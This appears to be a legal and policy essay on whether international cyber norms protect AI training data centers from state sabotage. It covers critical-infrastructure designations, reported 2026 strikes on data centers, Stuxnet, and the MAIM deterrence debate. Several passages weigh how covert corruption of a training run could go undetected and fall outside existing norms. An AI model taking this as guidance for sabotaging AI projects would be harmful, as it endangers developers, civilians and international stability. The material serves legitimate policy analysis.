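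Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states could rely on such sabotage. Cyberattacks alone may not stop a project, because its owner can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. Future developers may also spread a training run over many sites or put the computers underground. Rivals may find it hard to tell how far a project has progressed, and so when to attack. Nuclear missiles, by contrast, are very likely to cause the damage a state threatens.

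Growth makes the problem worse for the attacker. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys a fraction f of it without affecting the delivery of new ones. The number of years until the country is back to the stock it had before the attack is

t = log₂(1 + f)

By this measure, losing half the chips would set the country back about seven months, and losing 90 percent would set it back about eleven. Three years after the larger attack, the country would be only about two months behind its original schedule. No known cyberattack has come close to destroying 90 percent of a country's processors, so this calculation probably overstates what a saboteur could do.

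In other ways, the formula may understate the effect of an attack. It ignores the research that scientists could not do in the meantime, and investors might stop funding data centers that are repeatedly attacked. Attacking the few factories that make advanced chips would have longer-lasting effects, though it would hurt customers all over the world, possibly including the attacker. On the other hand, the victim's government might take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading project. The attack could then speed up that project by leaving it with more computing power than before.

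The best replies to Wildeford and Delaney are in the comments under their article. One defender of MAIM, apparently a co-author of the proposal, says that states could agree on red lines, such as a project in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. This would probably take months, and a rival could detect and disrupt it. Another argues that if such research made progress much faster, a short lead could become a large advantage in ability, so even a delay of a few weeks might matter if it came at the right moment. The same commenter concedes that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thinks neither is a serious obstacle yet, because security is terrible and there are few leading data centers.

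This reply answers the claim that short delays are worthless, but it doesn't show that digital sabotage would produce even a short delay when a government needed one. An intruder would have to keep secret access for months or years to systems that engineers constantly change, and then use it when the project was most heavily guarded. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that security at the leading projects will become much stricter as the stakes rise. If those projects became very resistant to hacking, a state that still wanted to stop one would have little left to threaten except missile strikes.

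Delays from repeated attacks could add up. In the example above, an attacker who forced a two-day shutdown every week would stretch a 90-day run to about 126 days. But the engineers would notice the first attack and look for how the attacker got in, and each success would make the next one harder. Corruption avoids this problem for as long as nobody finds it. Together, these arguments suggest that one successful operation might delay a developer by a few days to a few months. A delay of years would probably require a campaign that went undetected, as fast16 may have done, or the destruction of much more than computers.

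Nobody outside government can test this estimate very well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the history of international sabotage as an open research question and warns that much of the evidence is probably classified. For example, it took more than twenty years for anyone to explain publicly what Fast16 did, and its effect on the weapons program it was meant to slow is still unknown.

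## Does the norm protect AI data centers?

Norm (f) gives reasonable protection to a data center that runs services for banks and hospitals, and much less to one that only trains AI models. If the host state treats a training site as critical infrastructure, the norm covers an unlawful digital attack that breaks its machines, but probably not an attack that only stops or spoils the training run. The attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026 mostly fall outside the norm because the attackers used drones and missiles.

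### How governments classify data centers

Britain has the clearest designation. On September 12, 2024, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, added data centers to the country's critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The government gave smartphone photos, patient records and financial information as examples of what they hold, and did not mention AI training sites. A bill it introduced in November 2025 is more precise. It would regulate data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Any large training cluster would exceed the higher threshold.

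The European Union's NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, lists data center and cloud providers under digital infrastructure, one of its "sectors of high criticality." But its preamble leaves out data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. The directive therefore covers the infrastructure a developer uses when it rents processors from a cloud company, but may not cover a developer's own data center used to train its models.

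The United States has long defined critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy, or public health or safety. Data centers are not among the sixteen sectors listed in the presidential memorandum of April 2024, and most would come under information technology. Two executive orders from 2025 mention AI sites. One speeds up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI work, including training, but does not classify them as critical. The other directed the Secretary of Energy to begin designating AI data centers that work with the department's sites as "critical defense facilities," where appropriate. That label may bring a site more protection at home, but in a war it would also help an enemy argue that the site was a military target.

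Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act includes data storage and processing as a sector, but an asset in that sector generally qualifies as critical only if it primarily serves a government body or handles important data for the operator of another critical asset. A cluster that trains a company's own models would not meet this test, although the responsible minister can also privately declare an asset critical.

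China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure cover important networks and systems in fields such as communications, energy, finance and defense technology. The test is whether destruction, loss of function or a data leak would seriously harm national security, the economy or the public interest. Regulators in each field decide which systems qualify and notify the operators, but the regulations do not require a public list. A leading Chinese training cluster could easily qualify, and a foreign government might never find out that it had.

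None of these texts has a category for AI training. The European and Australian rules depend largely on whether a site serves anyone else, which is the criterion a private training cluster is least likely to meet. The American and Chinese definitions are more flexible, since officials could decide that losing the cluster would harm national security.

### What a designation asks of other states

These laws mostly give site operators duties, such as reporting break-ins and managing risks. They do not bind foreign governments, so if Britain designates a data center near London, a Chinese intelligence officer has no new legal obligation toward it.

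Britain's designation affects other states only through norm (f). States agreed that each of them decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so another government should accept Britain's decision and not unlawfully damage the site by digital means, even if its own law would classify the building differently. Britain would not have to prove that the site was important, but it would still have to show that the attack was intentional and broke international law.

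The state where a data center is located will usually be the one to designate it as critical infrastructure, whoever owns it. If an American company runs a data center in Bahrain, Bahrain has the most obvious claim to say whether Bahraini society depends on it.

### Four data centers

The table applies the norm's wording to four kinds of site. It assumes that the host state has designated the site as critical infrastructure, that there is no war, and that the attack is digital, is intentional and breaches an international obligation.

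| Site | Attack breaks equipment | Attack stops or corrupts the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud site serving banks and hospitals | Covered | Covered |
| Training cluster with no outside users | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Site that does both | Covered | Covered if the outside services suffer |
| Site running military AI | Covered | Doubtful |

The norm clearly covers the cloud site. If foreign hackers lock its storage and a hospital loses access to its patient records for a day, they have impaired the use of critical infrastructure to serve the public. The norm does not require infrastructure to serve the public directly, so it can apply even though the data center serves only the hospital. A power station usually sells its electricity to a distributor too. The 2021 UN language about infrastructure "supporting essential services" also favors protecting the data center.

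The training cluster is a harder case to judge. If the hackers switch off its cooling and override the safety limits until some of the processors burn out, they have damaged it, and on the natural reading the norm's reference to public services does not apply to damage. If they only stop the training run, or secretly alter the data so that the model turns out badly, they have impaired the cluster, but it was not yet providing a service to anyone.

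The owner could reply that the attack impaired a future service, because the model would have served millions of people. This stretches the text of the norm. A saboteur who delays the opening of a half-built hospital does harm, but no patient loses treatment that the hospital was already giving. The owner could also reply that a corrupted model is itself damaged infrastructure. This is arguable because the UN experts did not define damage, though most people would describe the file as damaged and the data center as intact. The norm might apply later if a hospital installed the faulty model and its services suffered, but the hospital would have to show that the attacker intended this.

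If a data center both trains AI and runs public services, whether the norm protects it depends on how precise the attack is. Cutting the power stops both the training run and a hospital's software, and an attacker who knows about the hospital can hardly call that disruption an accident. If the hackers disrupt only the training software, the cluster is no better protected than if it stood alone. Sharing a building with public services therefore gives a developer some protection, because not every attack is precise enough to spare those services.

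The norm has no exception for military infrastructure, and some states count defense among their critical sectors. Breaking the machines at a military AI site in peacetime would therefore violate the norm if it was unlawful. Interrupting the software would violate it only if national defense counts as a service to the public. It arguably does, but the UN's examples suggest otherwise, and no government appears to read the phrase so broadly.

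### What other law protects a site the norm misses

International law on force and sovereignty applies whether or not a state has designated a data center as critical infrastructure. If a state burned out thousands of processors in another country, the act could be a use of force, or at least a breach of sovereignty.

A military site also has protection that a private one lacks. The second Tallinn Manual counts key defense activities among the inherently governmental functions that other states may not interfere with. So an operation that interrupts an army's AI system without breaking anything could be unlawful even where norm (f) does not apply.

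The ban on intervention might help a government that runs its own AI program. If a foreign state openly threatened to keep sabotaging the program until the government ended it, that would be a clearer case of coercion than the secret use of Stuxnet against Iran. The ban is less useful to a private company whose training run goes wrong for no visible reason.

Criminal law covers nearly all of these attacks. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its parties to outlaw intentional damage to computer data and serious interference with computer systems. But it is aimed at individual offenders, and a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to extradite its own officers.

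Protection is therefore weakest against quiet corruption of a private training run. Such corruption breaks no equipment, interrupts no public service or government function, and might not violate sovereignty.

### The attacks of 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, apparently by a drone that hit nearby, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of deliberate military strikes on commercial data centers.

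Cloud companies divide each region into several separate sites, called availability zones, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes impaired two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates at once, which defeated the usual backup arrangements. Three large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. According to Mint's *Decoded*, Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies.

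Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had struck the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. According to Abuwasel, state media also called the sites legitimate targets because the US military used AI systems hosted by Amazon, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Amazon holds Pentagon cloud contracts, but Just Security found no public information that any military used these buildings. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorizes otherwise. Running AI software near the battlefield, where delays matter, would be a more plausible use of the buildings than storing such data.

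On March 31 Iranian state media threatened a list of American technology companies. *The Financial Times* reported another drone strike on Amazon in Bahrain on April 1, and Iranian media claimed a strike on an Oracle site in Dubai on April 2, according to Georgia Tech. Iran hit the Bahrain site with a missile on July 21 and said that Amazon provided cloud services for US military intelligence. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN report, counts at least five data centers in the region that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August.

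Reports of strikes inside Iran are less consistent. CNN says that the United States attacked one Iranian data center. Georgia Tech cites a report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, cites civil society reports of at least two strikes in Tehran, one on a site reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. If that link is real, the attackers would have a better legal argument for striking the site than for striking an ordinary bank's computers. It is not clear what the American or Israeli government has said about its reasons.

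Russia and Ukraine have also attacked each other's data centers. On September 23, a Russian strike destroyed the Kyiv site of MiroHost, a web hosting company. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's version of a *Scientific American* article. Days later, Russia hit two more centers in Kyiv. Its Defense Ministry said they processed and transmitted data for the Ukrainian army, according to Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026). The ministry also said a center struck in Dnipro provided Ukrainian forces with communications and fast internet. A Russian commentator told the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty that such sites also supported Ukrainian military AI.

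In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Its traffic fell by 94 percent, and users lost access to email, navigation and payments, according to CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres*. The sites also housed three supercomputers with Nvidia processors, so of these attacks, this one may have come closest to hitting an AI training facility. Ukraine then struck a data center of the Russian bank Sberbank, which said its operations were unaffected.

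The strikes on Yandex were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, an English version of a *Politico* report. But an unnamed senior official told *Politico* that the Ukrainians also wanted to show that "both sides can play in this game," and President Zelensky said the strikes had made social networks less toxic. A civilian data center does not become a lawful target because striking it would serve as retaliation or make social networks less toxic. Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Hosting bots or propaganda accounts is not enough to make a data center a lawful target either, as the legal scholar Kubo Mačák explains in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*.

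Third states seem to have said little about whether these attacks were legal. According to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?*, NATO officials confirmed that they already regard data centers as potential targets, but that statement describes a danger without condemning anyone. Most of the criticism has come from scholars. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) says that Iran's attacks were likely war crimes, and a researcher at RUSI thinks the strikes on Yandex probably violated the law of armed conflict.

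Still, Iran and Russia both justified their attacks by saying the targets helped an enemy's armed forces, and neither claimed a right to bomb purely civilian data centers. By the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Nicaragua case, an attacker that appeals to an exception tends to confirm the rule. But almost any large cloud company has a military customer, so the excuse is easy to make.

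### When is a data center a military objective?

A data center is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. These conditions come from Additional Protocol I, but they also bind Iran, Israel and the United States as customary law.

Whether a commercial data center qualifies as a military target depends on how armed forces use it now and how they plan to use it. A site that stores military intelligence or runs software for choosing targets would qualify, according to Just Security, but one that stores personnel records for park rangers would not. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not turn every Amazon building into a target, because each building must itself contribute to military action to qualify. Michael Schmitt of the Tallinn Manual makes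 the same point in a July 2026 primer on civilian infrastructure. As the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* summarizes his position, lawyers must assess each target separately, not a whole industry or network, and the advantage gained by attacking it must be military.

A data center that is training or updating a model for an army could be a military objective. Once the army has the finished model and no longer uses the site, the earlier training does not make it a military objective, because destroying the building would not take the model away. A laboratory that might someday sell a model to an army is even less likely to qualify, because the military advantage of attacking it would be speculative.

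Attackers must also answer these questions before they strike. If they are in doubt, the prevailing view is that they should presume the object is civilian. Iran, for example, could not lawfully bomb a site to find out what it was for.

Many data centers have both civilian and military customers. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues for assessing the building, the servers and the data separately. But under what Just Security calls the prevailing view, the whole object becomes a lawful target once its military use meets the test for a military objective.

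The attack must still be proportionate, meaning the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a building has twenty server halls and an army rents one of them. The United States and Israel would treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so the loss of the other nineteen halls would not count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count the loss of civilian servers that the attacker could identify, and would require the attacker to look for a less destructive method. Both approaches count foreseeable injuries elsewhere, for example if a hospital loses a system that keeps patients alive, but not mere inconvenience. A day without access to a bank account would matter only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

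If the army keeps copies of its data in three other places, destroying one site gains the attacker little, so even moderate civilian harm might be excessive. But an attacker can rarely see what runs on which server, and good security makes it even harder to find out.

Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine four legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian attacks. In *Data Centers at War*, another October article, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) consider the defender's side and point out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. A defending state must take feasible precautions, which may mean keeping military data out of buildings that also serve civilians. South Korea built a separate center for its defense data. According to Just Security, this kept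 a North Korean attack on the center in 2017 from affecting civilian services.

A training site is safer under norm (f) when it shares a building with a hospital's software, but under the rules that apply in wartime, putting military AI in that building would expose the hospital's software to attack.

### Digital attacks in wartime

A digital attack can be more humane than bombing. Just Security suggests that, at least in the Red Cross's view, an army that can cut off enemy access to particular servers by hacking might have to do that instead of bombing the building.

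But states disagree about how far the ordinary targeting rules apply to hacking (UNIDIR, 2026). On the restrictive reading, a cyber operation is an "attack" only if it causes physical harm, and digital data is generally not a protected object. The expansive reading also counts operations that make a system stop working as attacks, and it protects essential civilian data. The Lieber Institute's article on Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, concludes that disrupting payments and customer service for a few days while leaving the systems intact would not be an attack on any reading.

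Under the restrictive reading, a saboteur who corrupted a commercial training run in wartime would probably break no targeting rule. The expansive reading might not help the developer either, because it was designed with records such as medical and social security data in mind, and a partly trained chatbot is not obviously essential to civilians. *Scenario 12*, from CCDCOE, the center behind the Tallinn Manuals, treats the status of data as an open question.

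### Why the wartime rules do not settle peacetime sabotage

An army's permission to destroy military objectives applies only during an armed conflict. In peacetime, the United States may not destroy a Chinese data center that trains software for the Chinese army merely because the site would be a lawful target in a war. It would need a valid justification such as self-defense, an issue that Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes leaves aside.

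The purposes also differ. Advocates of sabotaging AI projects mostly want to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, possibly years before anyone uses the model in combat. A general fear of falling behind does not amount to a definite military advantage, so even if the wartime rules applied, they would not clearly allow such sabotage.

The strikes of 2026 are also poor evidence about norm (f), because Iran used drones, so neither Iran nor its critics had to discuss the norm. If Iran had disabled Amazon's sites in the Emirates by hacking, one could ask whether the Emirates had designated them as critical infrastructure and whether the military justification made the operation lawful. The strikes do show that governments consider data centers worth attacking, and O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, predicts that they will almost certainly become targets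 in conflicts short of war too.

An attack can also turn peace into war. Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain, which included the strikes on the data centers, started an armed conflict with both countries. A destructive enough digital attack on an AI data center might do the same. The law of armed conflict would then govern how both sides fought, but it would not excuse the attack that started the war.

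## Could a norm make sabotage of AI data centers more acceptable?

Norm (f) probably does little to make such sabotage more acceptable, because it is weak and is a rule against digital attacks. A narrower rule could have more effect. If states agreed to ban only careless or indiscriminate sabotage, a government could present a precise attack on a rival's training run as responsible behavior. Some advocates of sabotage already want people to see such attacks that way.

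### The argument

The worry rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule that protects some targets implies that others are open to attack.
2. Advanced training clusters may fall outside the rule, or an exception may apply to them.
3. A government that attacks such a cluster can therefore claim to respect the rule, and other governments will object less than they would have without it.

When a rule that protects some targets looks complete, people infer that it permits attacks on the rest, even though it strictly implies nothing about them. Drivers who see a sign banning parking from Monday to Friday, for example, reasonably assume that they can park on Saturday. The UN experts tried to prevent this inference in 2021, when they wrote that their examples of critical sectors did not condone attacks on anything they had left out. But that disclaimer is about sectors, so it does less to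 stop a government from drawing conclusions from the norm's legal condition or its reference to public services, both of which look deliberate.

The premise about training clusters is partly true because norm (f) probably does not cover a digital attack that only stops or spoils a private training run.

The conclusion that the norm could make sabotage more acceptable is the weakest part of the argument. The norm can reduce objections only if governments would otherwise have objected, and hardly any objected to Stuxnet, which came before the norm. An attacker who expects to stay hidden also may not need others to see the operation as acceptable. Still, the officials who must approve an operation, and allies who may find out about it, might want reassurance that it is acceptable. They could find it in the norm's gaps, in its exceptions, or in a contrast with harsher methods.

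### Gaps and exceptions

Suppose an intelligence agency alters the data in a private company's training run and investigators trace the attack back to it. The agency's government could say that it kept to norm (f) because no public service suffered. This might be correct, but it would persuade few people. The attack might still violate sovereignty, and to make this defense the government would have to admit to the attack, which governments almost never do.

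Exceptions are more useful to an attacker. Norm (f)'s legal condition allows a government that claims self-defense to also claim that it respected the norm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make this kind of argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war and that threatening to sabotage it can be a proportionate response.

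Under present law, self-defense does not justify sabotaging an AI data center, for much the same reason that it did not justify the sabotage at Natanz. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a lead in AI that might produce a decisive weapon in a few years does not make an attack imminent. The case is even weaker than the one against Iran, because the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment but has not ordered anyone to stop training AI.

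A state can take countermeasures only against a rival that has broken an obligation, and no treaty forbids states to build superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a possible future in which countries threaten to sabotage or otherwise retaliate against "norm-violating AI development." If that norm were binding, an injured state could call on the violator to stop and then respond with measures short of force. Interrupting a training run would be a better way to restore compliance than breaking a centrifuge, because the engineers could later restart from a saved copy. Secretly corrupting the run would be unsuitable, because a government will not return to compliance in response to a failure it blames on bad data.

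A treaty that limits AI development could do more to legitimize sabotage of data centers than any rule about infrastructure, because a breach could entitle other parties to take countermeasures, whereas a breach of a voluntary rule would not. The parties might want this, since it would give them a way to enforce the treaty.

### The milder method

A norm can also make one kind of attack more acceptable by concentrating disapproval on another. The best-known account of this effect is Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), which argues that the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against countries that could not retaliate in kind, partly because of a widespread belief that using them is wrong.

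She distinguishes several effects of this belief. Its regulative effect is to restrain leaders from using nuclear weapons. Its constitutive effects are that people came to classify these weapons as "weapons of mass destruction," unlike "conventional" ones, and to think that a civilized state does not use them. Permissive effects follow from this classification, usually unintentionally. Because people direct their disapproval at nuclear weapons, they may pay less attention to what other weapons do.

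Tannenwald's clearest example is the Gulf War of 1991. American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons against Iraq. But the coalition used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to small nuclear bombs. It also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died of disease and from a lack of food, clean water and medical care. She thinks the taboo helped to legitimize this kind of destruction. It is hard to be sure, because American bombers had also attacked power stations in the Korean War, when the taboo was much weaker.

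People who write about AI rivalry make a similar contrast between bombing and hacking. Jacob Stokes, a former US national security official, has considered how Washington might respond if China were about to develop AI that matches human abilities. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. Hacking looks moderate compared with a missile strike, but much less so compared with leaving the data center alone.

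Hacking looks moderate next to missiles because the UN Charter bans force and people fear war, not because of norm (f). Norm (f) weakens this contrast because it restricts digital attacks too. It does not mention missiles, so any permissive effect it had would be to make missiles look more acceptable. Tannenwald also notes that permissive effects tend to accompany highly developed norms. Norm (f), by contrast, is voluntary, and states have often ignored it.

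A rule that condemned only some kinds of digital sabotage would be more likely to make the other kinds more acceptable, because they would look better by comparison.

### Was Stuxnet a model of responsible sabotage?

*Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) proposes a rule that states should design their cyber operations to avoid indiscriminate damage. It illustrates the rule by comparing Stuxnet with NotPetya, which spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017.

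Once inside a network, NotPetya used stolen passwords and a Windows flaw to reach other computers, and it destroyed data without checking whose computer it was on. The shipping company Maersk lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. Stuxnet's sabotage routines, by contrast, stayed inactive outside their target. The oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network but suffered no damage. Kaminska and her co-authors conclude that Stuxnet met their standard and NotPetya did not. Their standard has the advantage that investigators can check whether an attack met it by examining the code, without proving what the attackers intended.

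In *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, Singer (2015) reaches a similar view by applying two principles from the law of war. The first is proportionality. Stuxnet hurt nobody, whereas Israel leveled the Osirak site with sixteen 2,000-pound bombs. The second is discrimination, which means sparing those who are not legitimate targets. Singer quotes the philosopher George Lucas, who joked that only someone running exactly 984 centrifuges had anything to fear. He also points out that each infected computer could pass Stuxnet to no more than three others, and that the code was set to expire in 2012.

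All this shows that the attackers took care to spare bystanders, but not that they were entitled to attack Natanz. Singer leaves open whether a preemptive attack on Iran's program was justified. His comparison with Osirak makes Stuxnet look restrained because it treats bombing as the alternative, but Stuxnet looks aggressive compared with further sanctions or inspections. He also relies on Iran having obtained the centrifuges illegally for illicit research, an accusation that few people could make about a company training an AI model.

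The rule that Kaminska and colleagues propose does not distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets, so malware that shut down one chosen hospital and spared every other would comply. They presumably expect other rules to protect the hospital, but fewer rules protect a private training cluster. Malware that looked for one company's training software and corrupted nothing else would meet their standard, and norm (f) might not cover it either. The legitimation argument is most convincing here, because a government that respected both rules could describe such an attack as an approved form of sabotage.

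Stuxnet itself may not be an example of what the proposed rule would allow. The rule applies to operations below the threshold of force, and the Tallinn experts placed Stuxnet above it.

Governments have given this argument some support. Britain criticized NotPetya's "indiscriminate design," and the White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate. Neither government said that careful sabotage would have been acceptable, although an official might infer that from their statements. Both have since condemned sabotage that did not spread around the world, the United States in Albania and Britain in Poland, but in each case the victim was an ally.

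Langner thought Stuxnet could be a textbook example of a just attack because it killed nobody. He added that this was a short-term view, and that in the long run Stuxnet had "opened Pandora's box."

### How MAIM is supposed to work

The most developed case for sabotaging AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote with two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in March 2025. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces, and that a state that lost control of superintelligence would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

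The paper argues that rivals could do this fairly easily, because developers' networks are open to spies and large data centers are hard to defend against missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. A government that understands this will expect others to sabotage any bid for dominance, and may decide not to make one. In this basic form, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation.

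The paper lists actions in order of increasing severity. The last column of the table adds how norm (f) would probably apply, assuming the host state has designated the site as critical infrastructure and the act is unlawful.

| Step | Examples | Does norm (f) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | No |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making processors fail more often | Yes to broken processors, probably not to a spoiled private run, no to theft |
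| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code | Yes, if they break equipment or interrupt public services |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants | No, because the means are not digital |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to assets unrelated to AI | Only to digital attacks |

Norm (f) therefore matters most in the middle of the ladder. A rule about one method can affect the choice among others. For example, a government that cared only about this norm would prefer quiet corruption and, if that failed, go straight to missiles. No sensible government would reason this way, since bombing another country breaks more important rules and may start a war.

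Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to limit harm to bystanders. They advise building large AI data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. They want rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 so that both stayed vulnerable.

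This advice would probably save lives in an attack. It would also weaken a site's protection under norm (f), which gives the least protection to remote clusters that serve no outside users.

A general ban on sabotaging AI projects would remove the threat that MAIM relies on, if states obeyed it. But states could keep that threat in place by agreeing only to spare data centers that run consumer services and power plants that supply towns, without addressing covert attacks on training runs. Such a partial rule would make sabotage less dangerous and more acceptable.

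Hendrycks and Khoja openly hope that sabotage will become more acceptable, which critics fear as a side effect of a norm. They predict that as governments grasp the danger of superintelligence, norms should become "more accepting" of efforts to disrupt it, and that states will then have no difficulty justifying such efforts. This is the view of two advocates, not of a government.

### The dispute over MAIM

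Critics mostly argue that MAIM would be unstable, partly because nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a war.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how devastating, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is not very good, because everyone notices a national blackout, but a company that automates slightly more of its research each month may never cross a line that a rival can see. Other states may also have left the grid alone for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

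Rapid progress could make this worse. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projected timelines are months to years.

A second problem is miscalculation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold adds that sudden advances could surprise states. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report both criticisms, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and agreed escalation ladders. They have a point, and *Against racing to AGI* also acknowledges that the risk of escalation rises in a race.

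But a policy of sabotage also creates confusion. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that training runs are unpredictable, which helps attackers conceal sabotage. For the same reason, a government that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary failure for it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer who fears sabotage from anyone has a reason to hold back. That is true before an attack, but afterward an angry government still has to decide whom to blame, and it may choose wrongly.

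The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If this deters China from attacking an American AI project, China's threat of sabotage is not credible. Otherwise, an attack could lead to nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone will always be unaware of it. A general unaware of the escalation ladder might mistake a disabled cooling system for the start of an invasion.

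Publishing the ladder would help with this, but governments would then have to say openly which kinds of sabotage they consider acceptable, which they have avoided since Stuxnet.

Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined rival might avoid the riskiest methods and would have to spend money on protection. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying sabotage would stop the race. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better hardware and algorithms would eventually undermine even a successful standoff.

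On balance, MAIM is more convincing as an explanation of why states may be tempted to sabotage each other than as a way to keep the peace. Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear which of these MAIM is meant to be. The difference matters because a norm can help prevent sabotage if states still need persuading, but will mostly affect their excuses if they are going to sabotage AI projects anyway.

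### How a norm could restrain sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney observe that people currently see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as outrageous. For MAIM to work, people would have to see large training runs as a provocation. Norm (f) helps preserve the current view for digital attacks, because a government that damages a designated data center has to explain why the damage was lawful.

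Tannenwald describes a similar effect for nuclear weapons. Agreements restricting them raised the burden of proof for using them by creating more forums where a leader would have to defend that choice. This can restrain even a leader who does not share the norm. In 1969 President Nixon's staff planned a major escalation in Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes, and he cancelled it after large public protests. Tannenwald thinks he had few moral objections of his own but feared the reaction of people who did. The protests were against the war in general, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear taboo contributed to his decision.

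She also sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained if he could have used small nuclear weapons in secret. This seriously limits a norm against digital sabotage, which is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. Fast16, for example, went unexplained for more than twenty years. Breaking a norm has consequences for an attacker only if somebody discovers the attack, so the norm should discourage a visible shutdown more than the quiet corruption of a model.

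When an attack does come to light, other governments can cite the norm, as the United States did after the attack on Albania. A country whose training cluster was attacked could do the same, and its diplomats would probably leave out the legal condition too, so vague wording can help the victim as much as the attacker.

Norm (f) is also voluntary and leaves other law intact, so it did not legalize any sabotage that was unlawful before 2015 by omitting it. Greater acceptance of precise sabotage could still change the law slowly, if states began to say it was legal and acted accordingly. As it stands, norm (f) seems more likely to restrain sabotage than to make it more acceptable, though the effect seems small. A rule that covered only indiscriminate sabotage could have either effect.

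### What evidence would distinguish the two predictions?

The predictions differ most for attacks that fall just outside a rule. If a partial rule legitimizes sabotage, governments would object less to an attack that ruins a training run after adopting the rule than before, and the attacker's defenders would cite the rule. If the rule restrains sabotage, criticism would spread to attacks it does not strictly cover, including some criticism from states that are not allies of the victim.

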